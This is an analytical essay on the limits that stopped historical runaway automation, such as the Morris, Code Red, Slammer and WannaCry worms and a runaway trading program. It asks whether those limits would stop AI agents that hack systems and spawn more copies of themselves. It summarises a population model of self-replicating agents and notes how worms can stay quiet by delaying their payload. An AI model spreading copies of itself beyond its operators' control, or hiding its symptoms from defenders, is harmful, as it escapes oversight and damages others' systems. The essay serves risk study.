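# Self-limiting factors in historical runaway automation, and whether they would limit AI agents

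## Runaway growth and the kinds of limit that stop it

Runaway automation is any automated system that keeps acting, at growing scale or cost, beyond what its operators intended or can promptly stop. The best-known cases are computer worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another without human help. Trading programs have also run away, sending unwanted orders faster than staff could cancel them. Protective switches in power grids have run away too, because disconnecting overloaded lines pushes the load onto the remaining lines. Some of these events cost billions of dollars, but none became a catastrophe.

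AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. They can now break into real computer systems, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) modeled what would happen if they used that ability to start more agents. This makes older cases of runaway automation, such as worms and trading programs, newly relevant. Whether the limits that stopped those programs would also stop capable agents depends on what the limits were.

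Some of the limits that stopped runaway automation in the past were self-limiting factors, which arise from the runaway process or its surroundings without anyone acting to stop it. Others were imposed limits, such as a trading halt, a patch or a shutdown, which people designed or applied to stop the process. Imposed limits usually need someone to notice the problem, have access to the system and act in time.

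The Code Red worm, which attacked web servers running Microsoft software in July 2001, reached both kinds of limit on the same day. The attacker had imposed one by programming the worm to stop spreading at midnight Universal Time. But *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports from traffic records that the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours earlier. By then the worm had already found most of the servers it could infect. The midnight stop was also incomplete, because computers with wrong clocks kept the worm alive, and it spread again on August 1.

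Here, a catastrophe means harm on a national or global scale that nobody can repair. Other writers define it differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected and allows for eventual recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about permanent loss for humanity as a whole, supports the stricter requirement that the harm be irreparable. It argues that severe disruption does not establish permanent loss, and that anyone who claims such a loss must explain why realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable.

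This is a high bar. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya, a 2017 worm, did damage on the order of $10 billion, which plausibly makes it the costliest cyberattack ever. It still falls well short of the bar, because the losses were mostly revenue and clean-up costs, which companies can recover. A worm ten times as expensive might fall short too, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is less reassuring than it sounds.

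### Total harm and the five limits

A rough formula helps to separate the limits:

total harm = hosts or accounts reached × harm to each per unit of time × duration

A host is a computer or device on which a worm or agent runs or could run. Halstead and Righetti use two factors, the number of infections and the cost per infection, and count duration as part of the cost. They estimate that NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected system. WannaCry, another 2017 worm, infected about 230,000 systems, so at the same cost per system they get an upper bound of about $4 billion for its total cost.

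Duration should be a separate term in the formula because so much of the cost comes from it. Halstead and Righetti review three scenarios of extreme worm attacks drawn up by the insurer Lloyd's. In the mildest, direct losses total $59 billion, of which $50 billion is lost productivity and consumption and only $8 billion is the cost of cleaning the machines.

The formula overstates harm at large scale. A company that finds a tenth of its computers infected may have to stop work, so infecting the rest adds less harm. Cleaning 100 million devices also doesn't necessarily cost a hundred times as much as cleaning one million, since the same methods work for both. The formula is mainly useful for showing where each limit acts.

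| Limit | Factor it acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Host saturation | Hosts reached | More and more attempts land on hosts that already run a copy |
| Self-caused crashes | Hosts reached | A copy that brings down its host can no longer spread from it |
| Finite capital | Harm to each account, and duration | Losses end when the money or credit runs out |
| Conspicuous symptoms | Duration | Slow machines, missing files or strange prices alert people, who step in |
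| Physical bottlenecks | Hosts reached in a given time | Bandwidth, computing power or distance holds down the pace |

A crash can harm a machine's owner while also stopping the machine from spreading the worm. Code Red II, which appeared in August 2001 and was unrelated to the original Code Red worm, took over servers running Windows 2000 but only crashed those running Windows NT, so the NT servers never infected other machines. The Morris worm of 1988 is the classic case of a worm whose copies overloaded their own hosts.

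An owner's capital limits both how much harm a runaway program can do and how long it can run. The best-known example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran out of control in 2012. Suppose a trading program loses $5 million a minute and its owner has $300 million. The program can run for an hour, or for half an hour if it loses money twice as fast, and the owner loses $300 million either way. Creditors bear any debt beyond that, so the limit protects the owner's counterparties less than it may seem to.

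Conspicuous symptoms only partly fit the definition of a self-limiting factor, because the process produces them but a person has to stop it. They are on the list because a process with less obvious symptoms would have run for longer. They are also the easiest of the five factors to eliminate, since a program can delay its payload, the part that does something to the host besides spreading, until it has reached many machines.

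Physical bottlenecks mostly affect the speed of growth. For worms, the usual bottleneck is the network. According to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, which adapts models of human epidemics to computers, often the only limit on a worm's rate of infection is that its own traffic fills the available bandwidth.

### Saturation and the logistic equation

The standard description of growth that runs out of room is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published in 1838 to describe populations:

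dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of hosts running a copy at time t, and dI/dt is how fast that number rises. N is the number of hosts the process can reach. The growth rate r is the number of new copies each copy produces per unit of time at the start, when nearly every host is free. The term 1 − I/N is the share of hosts still free. Growth per copy is 1 percent slower than at the start when 1 percent of hosts are taken, and half as fast when half are taken.

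At first the term in brackets is so close to one that growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. Staniford and colleagues fitted this equation to the traffic that Code Red sent to one site and got a rate of about 1.8 new infections per infected server per hour, which gives a doubling time of about 23 minutes. Their model assumes that every copy spreads equally fast and picks its targets at random, that no host recovers, and that nobody patches or disconnects anything during the outbreak. These are strong assumptions, but the curve matched the data reasonably well.

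An invented example shows how little saturation does in the early stages. Start with one copy and 10,000 reachable hosts. The solution of the equation is then

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−rt))

The worm has infected half the hosts when e^(rt) equals N − 1, or 9,999. This takes about 13.3 (log₂ 9,999) early doubling times. After ten doubling times, the worm has infected 929 hosts, compared with 1,024 if the supply of hosts were unlimited, so the limit has barely slowed it. Growth slows more after that, and the worm reaches 90 percent of the hosts after about 16.5 doubling times and 99 percent after about 19.9.

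Saturation caps the size of an outbreak but hardly delays it. The worm needs 14.3 doubling times to infect half of 20,000 hosts, only one more than it needs to infect half of 10,000. At Code Red's pace, infecting half of 10,000 hosts would take a little over five hours, and doubling the number of hosts would add 23 minutes. Even a thousandfold increase in hosts adds only ten doubling times.

Even that small delay disappears for a worm that guesses addresses at random. The example held r constant, but such a worm finds targets more often when there are more of them, so doubling the number of vulnerable hosts in the same address space doubles the growth rate. The larger population would then be infected in little more than half the time. Patching had the opposite effect on Code Red, lowering both the number of servers it could infect and its growth rate. When the worm returned on August 1,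 its rate had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour, from which Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40 percent as many servers were still vulnerable. Slowing the guesses also delays the spread. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives the time to reach any chosen share of hosts as inversely proportional to the scanning rate, the number of addresses each copy tries in a given period.

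### The reproduction number

The logistic equation assumes that growth gets going at all. Whether it does depends on the reproduction number, the average number of working new copies that each copy produces:

R = attempts per copy × chance that an attempt succeeds

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* applies this to worms that pick addresses at random. The internet's older addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses, and about 360,000 belonged to servers vulnerable to Code Red, so roughly one guess in 11,930 could succeed. A copy that made 11,930 guesses before someone removed it would, on average, just replace itself, which is an R of one. The paper proves that a worm is certain to die out if and only if R is one or less. If every copy stopped at 10,000 guesses, an R of about 0.84, the outbreak would stay below 360 machines with a probability of 99 percent.

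An R above one makes lasting growth possible but does not guarantee it, because the first few copies may by chance produce too few others. If each copy produces 1.5 others on average, through independent random guesses, a line that starts with one copy has about a 42 percent chance of dying out. Once hundreds of copies are running, the chance that all their lines die out is negligible.

R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, depends on how many attempts a copy makes in total and how likely each is to succeed, however slowly it makes them. A congested network delays a worm but leaves R unchanged if the copies survive to try again later. A crash lowers R because the copy loses its remaining attempts. Saturation lowers R by reducing the chance that each attempt succeeds. If R starts at two and hosts that lose their copy can be infected again, growth stops when half the hosts are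 infected, because each copy then only replaces itself.

Crawley and Tanaka set up a similar balance for AI agents. In each interval, an agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of the existing agents also disappears in each interval, because their computing budgets run out or defenders find them and shut them down. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, or equivalently if the reproduction number κq/μ is above one.

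They then let the agents cooperate, so that the chance of success rises with the size of the group. In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs to succeed 20 percent of the time to maintain its size, so it shrinks. A group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. A test on a small group could therefore miss the danger of runaway growth.

The figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured whether real agents have such a threshold or where it lies. The model also leaves out two of the five limits. It omits saturation because computing power and stolen credentials never run short, and it omits conspicuous symptoms because a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Crawley and Tanaka state both assumptions and show where a fuller model would change them. As it stands, the model can show when growth would start but not where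 it would end.

### Three questions for each case

The historical record can help with that second problem if we answer the same three questions for each case: what ended the growth, what would have happened without that limit, and whether the limit depended on a defect in the code.

WannaCry shows why all three matter. Before encrypting files and demanding a ransom, the worm checked whether a certain nonsense web address led to a live page. If it did, the worm left the files alone. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address, and this imposed limit sharply slowed the damage.

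Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm's infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that pace had continued for another 13 hours and nobody had installed the available patch, the worm would have reached all of the roughly 400 million computers then vulnerable to it, and proportional damage would have been nearly $4 trillion. They consider this figure far too high, because growth would probably have slowed substantially once the worm had infected a third to a half of those computers, giving defenders more time to patch and disconnect. They estimate damage on the order of $100 billion for worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya.

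On the third question, Halstead and Righetti treat the web-address check as an avoidable mistake by the attackers, though nobody outside the attackers' group knows why it was there. They warn that future AI could help attackers avoid such mistakes.

People can remove a defect quickly even without AI. The first version of Code Red, which appeared on July 13, 2001, started its random-number generator from the same value on every machine, so all its copies worked through the same lists of addresses. It spread linearly and infected few servers. A version without that bug began to spread on July 19 and infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

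## The Morris worm, 1988: copies that overloaded their own hosts

Around 1980, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the first programs called "worms", to put idle office computers to work at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes running them on a network of more than 100 machines. Each worm had a set number of segments, one per machine. A new segment loaded only on an idle machine that accepted the request, so the worms didn't break in anywhere. When a segment disappeared, the others looked for another machine to run a replacement.

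One night the researchers left a small worm running, and by morning it had crashed machines all over the building. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way to a new machine. Any machine that loaded the bad copy crashed at once, leaving the worm a segment short, so it tried the next machine. Restarted machines soon crashed again, and some of the others were behind locked doors. The researchers finally sent a signal over the network that stopped every segment, an imposed limit they had built in beforehand out of a vague worry that something like this might happen. By then, 100 machines had crashed.

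Crashes usually slow a worm, but at PARC they spread the damage because the worm replaced each segment lost in a crash by starting a new one on another machine. The researchers later wrote a program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm on November 2, 1988, into an internet of about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he aimed to expose weak security with a program that would spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. The worm had no stop signal, so when Morris saw how fast it was multiplying, all he could do was ask a friend to help send out a warning.

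### The population control and the one-in-seven rule

To go unnoticed, the worm had to avoid filling a host with copies of itself. Its mechanism for this is known in detail because several groups captured the program and turned it back into readable code. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, and Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, worked from this recovered code and give essentially the same account:

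1. A new copy started on the host and tried to infect at least one other machine.
2. With a probability of one in seven, it then skipped the remaining steps and ran indefinitely.
3. Otherwise it looked for an older copy listening on the same host. If it found none, it became the listener itself.
4. If it found one, the two copies exchanged random numbers, in effect tossing a coin, and the loser set a flag to quit.

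A copy that skipped the check also didn't listen for other copies, so no later coin toss could remove it. Spafford calls these copies immortal, although restarting the computer still killed them.

A losing copy kept running until it had tried more than ten common passwords on the host's accounts. Seeley calculates that this took at least 15.5 minutes, during which the copy attacked at least eight other machines. New copies also kept arriving, because a copy did not inherit its parent's list of infected machines and so attacked the parent's host again.

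Errors in the worm's check for other copies created more immortal copies. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that if several copies started on a clean host within a few seconds of each other, only one could become the listener. The rest stopped checking and kept running. Copies also kept running when a host was so busy that the exchange of numbers timed out, so the control worked worst on the hosts that already had the most copies.

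Nobody measured how much each flaw contributed. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing errors.

In the recovered code, a new copy of the worm checked for an existing one only after it was already running, and it had a random one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, so every repeat infection added a copy, which ran for at least a quarter of an hour. The Second Circuit gives the usual retelling, in which the worm checked first and stayed away from computers that already had a copy, except every seventh time, when it copied itself anyway. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* repeats this, citing court documents. In that version, six out of seven attempts to reinfect a computer would have added almost no load.

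According to the court, Morris adopted the rule because he worried that administrators would program their computers to answer yes falsely, which would have protected them from the worm. But he underestimated how often copies would reach a host that already had one. Seeley thought the weak control might have been a deliberate compromise between fast spread and low load, while Spafford blamed a poor understanding of how the worm would spread. The court's account fits Spafford's view better, since Morris chose the rule on purpose but misjudged its effect.

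### Illustration: how copies accumulate on one host

Suppose that 30 new copies start on a host every hour, the coin toss always works and nobody steps in. According to Spafford's chronology, a physics department machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours, which gives about 30 new copies an hour if every attempt succeeds.

Let a be the number of arrivals per hour, t the hours since they began and T the minimum stay of a copy that runs the check, 15.5 minutes or about 0.26 hours. After the first quarter of an hour, the number of new copies running is at least

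at/7 + (6/7)aT

The first term is the number of immortal copies, which grows by about 4.3 an hour without limit. The second is the number of copies still within their minimum stay, which remains at about 6.6.

| New copies running after | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recovered code | 11 | 24 | 58 |
| The same code without the one-in-seven rule | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The court's version | 4 | 17 | 51 |

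The slow exit alone would have kept about eight copies running on each host, but the one-in-seven rule made the number grow for as long as copies kept arriving.

Real hosts filled up faster than this. The worm reached the main computer science machine at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. Seeley's log shows it hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable 77 minutes later. If all 100 had been copies of the worm, which is an exaggeration, the formula would require about 250 arrivals an hour. The example leaves out feedback between hosts. More copies on one machine meant more attacks on its neighbors, whose copies attacked it in return.

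Killing the copies helped only briefly. At 1:20 a.m. an administrator at Utah removed them, but 21 minutes later the load average, roughly the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was 27. On a normal evening it was 2 or less.

### From release to recovery

Spafford compiled a chronology from mail messages and other reports. The main events, in Eastern time, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
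| November 2, 5 to 6 p.m. | The worm starts running at Cornell and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 10:04 p.m. | It enters a gateway machine at Berkeley, where staff soon notice an unusual load |
| 11:40 p.m. | Berkeley staff identify two of its ways in and start shutting down network services |
| November 3, about 2:30 a.m. | A warning goes out to a mailing list |
| About 6 a.m. | Keith Bostic at Berkeley sends out the first patch |
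| 11:30 a.m. | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the mail links between the military and research networks |
| 9:20 p.m. | Purdue University staff confirm a simple way to block infection |
| November 4 | Teams at MIT and Berkeley finish decoding the program |
| November 8 | Most machines are back online and traffic is close to normal |

Monitoring equipment recorded the last infection attempt in early December, and some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks.

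The first few hours are much less certain. Spafford says the worm reached the RAND Corporation in California at 6:30 p.m., Eichin and Rochlis say about 9, and Seeley says 9:24. The records are too poor for anyone to fit a growth curve or work out a doubling time the way Staniford and colleagues did for Code Red.

The slowest part of the recovery was getting the fixes to the people who needed them. Disconnecting a site completely protected it, but many sites turned off only their mail, because the attack through the mail program was the first one anyone understood. Eichin and Rochlis call this a serious mistake. The worm had other ways in, and the instructions for stopping it traveled by mail.

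The warning Morris wanted sent was among the messages that got stuck. Andy Sudduth, his friend at Harvard, posted it anonymously at 3:34 a.m. on November 3, with three steps for blocking the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that it was held at a mail relay for 20 hours, but the mail headers they reprint show a delay of about 47. The Second Circuit attributes the delay to a clogged network, whereas Seeley reports that the relay was down because its operators were fighting the worm. If Seeley is right, the operators' efforts to limit the worm delayed the instructions for blocking it.

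Congestion certainly delayed other messages. Gateways that stayed up used much of their capacity to carry the worm between networks. On Thursday morning Purdue's machines were so overloaded that Spafford could not read his mail, which included Bostic's patch. He forwarded the patch at 8:18 a.m., but it did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m.

Some of the delay had causes other than load. A programmer at Berkeley worked out how the worm attacked a user-lookup service early on Thursday, but his colleagues didn't read his message for about 12 hours. That afternoon Purdue found that the worm had reinfected machines whose mail program had already been patched. Bostic sent out patches for both flaws that evening, but they arrived damaged, and many sites had no usable copy until Friday.

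### Which machines the worm could infect, and how many it did

The worm could take over only VAX computers from Digital Equipment and Sun-3 computers from Sun Microsystems, and only if they ran the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system or a close derivative. It first sent a short starter program as source code, which the target machine compiled. The starter then fetched the main program, which was already compiled. Morris had included versions for only these two kinds of computer, so others could not run the main program or infect anything else, though they might waste some time on the starter.

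Some sites escaped infection for this reason. Ohio State University had no known machines of the type the worm could infect, and the University of Pennsylvania counted 210 attempts in 12 hours, none of which succeeded.

This limit depended on Morris's choices. Spafford lists five other kinds of machine on the network that Morris could have compiled the worm for. The starter had room for 20 files but carried only three. The attack on the user-lookup service worked only against VAX machines, but when Spafford asked three graduate students to write a Sun-3 version, it took them less than three hours.

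The evidence is thin and doesn't support an estimate much more precise than a few thousand infected machines. Spafford wrote in 1991 that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of the network, which would be under 3,000 machines. His later *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10 percent, citing only "some estimates". Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, says at least one computer in 20, and adds that nobody ever mapped the spread systematically. The lowest figure may be too low. Eichin and Rochlis quote a message from Stanford saying that the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, of which there were about 2,500. Unless that was exaggerated, a total below 3,000 would leave few infections at all other sites combined.

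### Overload as both damage and alarm

Nearly all the harm from the worm came from overload and from people's efforts to stop it. The worm deleted no files except its own, changed no data and left nothing behind to act later. Programs failed when hosts ran out of resources, and some machines crashed. Administrators restarted computers in the middle of long jobs and worked around the clock. Some mail took several days to arrive because gateways were closed, and research projects missed deadlines. At one institution, frightened managers had every disk wiped that had been online. The Second Circuit puts the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per installation.

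Eichin and Rochlis regard the faulty reinfection check as critical to the worm's defeat, because the rising load it caused led people to notice the worm and fight back. Berkeley's staff noticed it shortly after it arrived, about five hours after the release.

The overload was easy to notice but hard to attribute to a worm. Staff at the MIT Media Lab who spotted the worm on Wednesday night mistook it for a runaway local program. They killed the processes, went out for dinner, and only afterwards realized what it was. Spafford at first blamed the slow machines at Purdue on a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

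Overload may also have slowed the spread, but the evidence for this is weak. Princeton's main computer, for example, crashed at a load average of 68. Until a host crashed, though, extra copies helped the worm spread. Each copy shuffled its list of targets differently, so a host with many copies attacked more machines, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but it often returned within minutes. As far as the records show, the outbreak ended because people patched and disconnected their machines. The overload mattered mainly because it led them to start doing this within hours.

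### If the population control had worked

If every host had run exactly one copy, most of the harm would not have happened, because a single copy used little of a machine's capacity and destroyed nothing. The worm would have lasted longer, but the total harm would almost certainly have been smaller because it would have done almost no harm to each host.

It would not have stayed hidden forever. The worm left odd messages in system logs and sometimes stray files, and machines that it failed to infect recorded its attempts. But such traces are easy to ignore. As early as October 26, the Media Lab's logs contained scattered error messages of a kind that often preceded an infection, but nobody checked them until after the outbreak. Eichin and Rochlis think these early messages were probably accidental.

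A quiet version would have spread more slowly, because fewer copies would have been attacking. But it would have had days instead of hours before anyone responded, so it would probably have reached more of the vulnerable machines. Seeley mentions security flaws, discovered in the following weeks, that would have let the worm thoroughly destroy a system. A worm that waited a week and then wiped its hosts could have hit most of the vulnerable VAX and Sun-3 machines at once, with no slowdown to warn anyone. Even this would have fallen far short of a catastrophe, since the network had only about 60,000 computers and mostly served researchers.

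The control was hard to get right. If new copies always withdraw from a host that seems to have one, defenders can protect a machine by running a harmless fake, which is the vaccine Morris feared. Orman adds that a quiet worm needs a way to tell which hosts already have a copy that uses very few resources. Copies could share that information with each other, but the messages might expose them or let defenders interfere. In 2003 she still described the design of such a worm as a possible research topic. Conficker, a later worm, spread widely while leaving its hosts usable. Some of the AI-driven worms that researchers tested in 2026 avoid infecting the same host twice.

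## The Slammer worm, 2003: full networks and too few targets

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, overloaded the networks between computers, whereas the Morris worm had overloaded the computers themselves. Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 or a smaller edition that came with other products. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

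Most of the evidence comes from Moore, Paxson and colleagues, a team that included CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. They found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the worm infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. The larger Code Red outbreak had taken most of a day to spread. Slammer slowed down as it filled the available bandwidth, which also caused most of the damage, and it stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable servers.

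### Random scanning and the wait for replies

Both worms spread by random scanning, in which each copy kept guessing internet addresses. With 75,000 vulnerable servers among 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) addresses, only about one guess in 57,000 could succeed, so the worm's speed depended on how fast each copy could guess.

Code Red tried new addresses slowly because it had to wait for replies. To open a web connection, a computer sends a request and must wait for an answer before it can send any data. Most random addresses never answer, so most attempts lasted until they timed out. Each copy made about a hundred attempts in parallel, but nearly all of them were waiting at any given moment. More parallel attempts would have helped only up to a point, because each takes up memory and processor time. Network engineers call such a worm latency-limited.

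Slammer didn't have to wait for replies, because the whole program was 376 bytes long and fit into a single packet, which a vulnerable server ran as soon as it arrived. With its headers, the packet was 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits. A copy with a connection of one megabit per second could therefore send about 300 packets a second, and one with a 100-megabit connection about 30,000. Slammer was bandwidth-limited, meaning that the capacity of the connection determined how fast a copy could send packets. Moore and colleagues saw one copy reach 26,000 packets a second and estimated an average of about 4,000 per copy in the early phase.

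Staniford and colleagues had predicted such worms the year before. They expected more than 100 guesses a second even from poor connections, and Slammer averaged 40 times that.

| | Code Red, July 19, 2001 | Slammer, January 25, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the worm | About 4,000 bytes | 376 bytes |
| Limit on each copy's early pace | Waiting for replies | Bandwidth of its connection |
| Guesses per copy per second | 6 to 11 | About 4,000 |
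| New infections per copy at the start | 1.6 to 1.8 an hour | About 7 a minute |
| Published doubling time | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from the growth rate | 23 to 26 minutes | About 6 seconds |
| Hosts infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Time taken | Under 14 hours | Mostly within 10 minutes |

### How researchers measured the outbreak

Nobody could watch the infected servers directly, so Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, used a network telescope, a range of addresses that should have received no traffic. A packet that arrives there usually comes from a program that is guessing addresses. The telescope effectively covered one address in 16,384. Because the worm guessed at random, the researchers could multiply the packets they saw by 16,384 to estimate the worldwide total. It passed 55 million guesses a second about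 three minutes after the worm began to spread, which corresponds to some 3,400 packets a second at the monitored addresses.

The timing is less certain than the total. The most accurate record, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, has a gap that starts after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, just before the peak. The team's other records were samples, too coarse to show changes over a few seconds. But all the records from address ranges of known size gave consistent peak rates.

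The figure of 75,000 hosts is a minimum. The team counted 74,856 different addresses sending the worm in the first half hour, but some copies never tried a monitored address because of flaws in the worm's random-number generator. New Scientist's *Slammer worm chokes the internet* reports an early estimate of 250,000 from the antivirus company McAfee, which is probably too high. With that many targets, a copy making 4,000 guesses a second would have infected about 14 others a minute, twice the rate Moore and colleagues measured.

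### Checking the doubling times

The published doubling times are probably somewhat too long. Moore and colleagues estimated that each early copy of Slammer infected about seven others a minute, give or take one, and equated this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. That is roughly the time one copy takes to infect one more, or 60 seconds divided by seven. But each new copy starts infecting others at once, so the population doubles sooner. The formula ln 2/r, where r is the infection rate per copy, gives about 6 seconds.

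Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes seems to come from the same kind of division. Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted a rate of 1.6 new infections per copy per hour in *Code-Red*, and 60 divided by 1.6 is 37.5. The logarithmic formula gives 26 minutes for that rate and 23 minutes for Staniford and colleagues' rate of 1.8. By either method, Slammer doubled more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

Slammer's growth rate can also be predicted from the way it worked:

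r = 4,000 guesses a second × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 infections per second

This is about 4.2 infections a minute, with a doubling time of just under 10 seconds. The fair comparison is with a doubling time of 6 seconds, or about seven infections a minute, rather than the published 8.5 seconds, so the prediction is within a factor of two. Seven infections a minute would have required about 6,700 guesses a second from each copy, or about 125,000 vulnerable servers. Either is possible, since 4,000 guesses a second is a rough average and 75,000 servers is a minimum.

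Sources disagree on how fast each copy of Code Red made guesses, and the same calculation helps to choose between their figures. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed roughly 11 guesses a second. With 360,000 targets, each copy would then cause 3.3 infections an hour, about twice the measured rate. San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003) gives six guesses a second, or 1.8 infections an hour, which is much closer to the measured rate.

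### Congestion slowed the worm, but the supply of servers capped it

At the peak, 55 million guesses a second divided among 75,000 copies is about 730 each. Early copies had averaged about 4,000 a second, so congestion had cut each copy's rate by more than four fifths. If the worm had infected only 50,000 servers after three minutes, the rate would have been 1,100 each, still a drop of nearly three quarters.

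Staniford (2003) wrote in *Worm Bandwidth*, a message to a mailing list of network operators, that Slammer's spread had slowed dramatically after about 40 seconds. He did not know whether the bottlenecks were at the edge of the internet, where organizations connect to it, or in the middle.

*PSU worm modeling and emulation project* (Kesidis, 2005) showed that bottlenecks in sites' internet connections could explain the slowdown. The model has about 4,100 sites with 18 vulnerable servers each. The first server infected at a site fills its internet connection, and the other 17 have to share that connection once they are infected. Total guessing then grows with the number of infected sites, while the rate per copy falls to an eighteenth of its initial value. The model reproduces the measured rates fairly well, but each copy starts at 15,000 guesses a second, which would mean about 15 infections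 a minute, twice the measured number. The mechanism is therefore more convincing than the exact figures.

Congestion delayed Slammer by eight minutes at most. At seven infections per copy per minute, a worm with enough bandwidth would have needed about two minutes to spread from one copy to 90 percent of 75,000 servers. Slammer did so within ten. Operators began to block the worm's packets within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every server it could.

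Even when congestion slowed it, the worm guessed addresses fast enough to run out of targets quickly. At 55 million guesses a second, it took 78 seconds to make as many guesses as there are addresses. If spread evenly, its guesses would have hit 90 percent of all addresses in three minutes. Moore and colleagues say this took a little more than ten minutes, but don't show the calculation. Addresses behind overloaded connections presumably received fewer packets, which may explain some of the difference.

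If ten times as many servers had been vulnerable, the worm would have infected roughly ten times as many in about the same few minutes. This is because once congestion has fixed the total number of guesses per second, the time needed to find 90 percent of the targets does not depend on how many there are. Microsoft had sold a million copies of SQL Server 2000, according to Associated Press' *Internet Attack Rattles Assumptions*. Most were presumably patched, behind a firewall or not connected to the internet, so there were few targets partly because of precautions people had taken earlier.

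A worm can still cause an outbreak when it has few targets. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Before Slammer, experts thought that programs running on 20,000 machines or fewer were poor targets for a scanning worm, because a random guess would rarely find one.

Code Red also came close to exhausting its targets, but the evidence is less clear-cut than for Slammer, which ran out of targets before anyone had time to interfere. Moore, Shannon and Brown recorded Code Red's return on August 1, 2001, when it infected nearly 30,000 new hosts in the busiest hour. The hourly number stayed above 20,000 for several hours, then dropped as uninfected servers became hard to find. But people had time to patch and disconnect machines during a Code Red outbreak. Zou, Gong and Towsley attribute part of the worm's slowdown in July to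 such countermeasures, and part to congestion and router trouble that its own traffic caused.

### Why congestion was also the main harm

A server infected with Slammer sent packets as fast as it could, and at most sites one such server could send more than the internet connection could carry. Every computer at the site then lost its connection, whether or not it was infected. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), John Kristoff, a former network operator at DePaul University, recalls that a handful of infected machines made the university's connection essentially unusable.

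The traffic also crashed network equipment, including several switches in the computer science department at the University of California, Berkeley. Moore and colleagues think the number of packets and the constant stream of new destinations exhausted the devices' processors or memory.

The worm disrupted services that few people expected to depend on the internet. Many customers of Bank of America and some large Canadian banks could not withdraw cash from ATMs that Saturday. Near Seattle, dispatchers for two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments worked with paper and pencil for hours. The website of Countrywide Financial, the largest US home lender, was down for most of Monday. Airlines canceled flights, and the worm affected Finland's telephone system. It also clogged Bank of America's network, but the Taipei Times (2003) found no reports of stolen money or compromised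 customer records at the bank.

The most alarming case was at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003), the worm entered through a consultant's line that bypassed the company's firewall, which would have blocked it. Its traffic disabled a display of safety data for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for more than 6 hours. The control and protection systems kept working and, according to an NRC press release (2003), the reactor was already shut down.

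The internet as a whole was disrupted less than early reports suggested. eWeek quoted a security company's claim that five of the internet's 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system for looking up internet names, had gone down overnight. Aldridge, Karrenberg and colleagues checked all 13 from 60 places and found serious connection problems at only two, with no loss of service overall (*Sapphire/Slammer Worm Impact on Internet Performance*, 2003). They also measured about 2,350 paths between 49 machines around the internet. About 40 percent of the paths became slower or lost more packets, but a fifth of the machines accounted for 86 percent of the affected paths. Most of the trouble was at individual sites or their immediate providers, and most of the main long-distance links were fine.

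These measurements partly answer Staniford's question about the bottlenecks. He reasoned that the internet can withstand such worms if it has more capacity in the middle than at the edges, because full connections at the edges then keep most of the traffic out of the middle. The bottlenecks that cut off infected sites thus also protected everyone else. Staniford doubted that this would always hold, because he thought economics tended to favor more capacity at the edges than in the middle.

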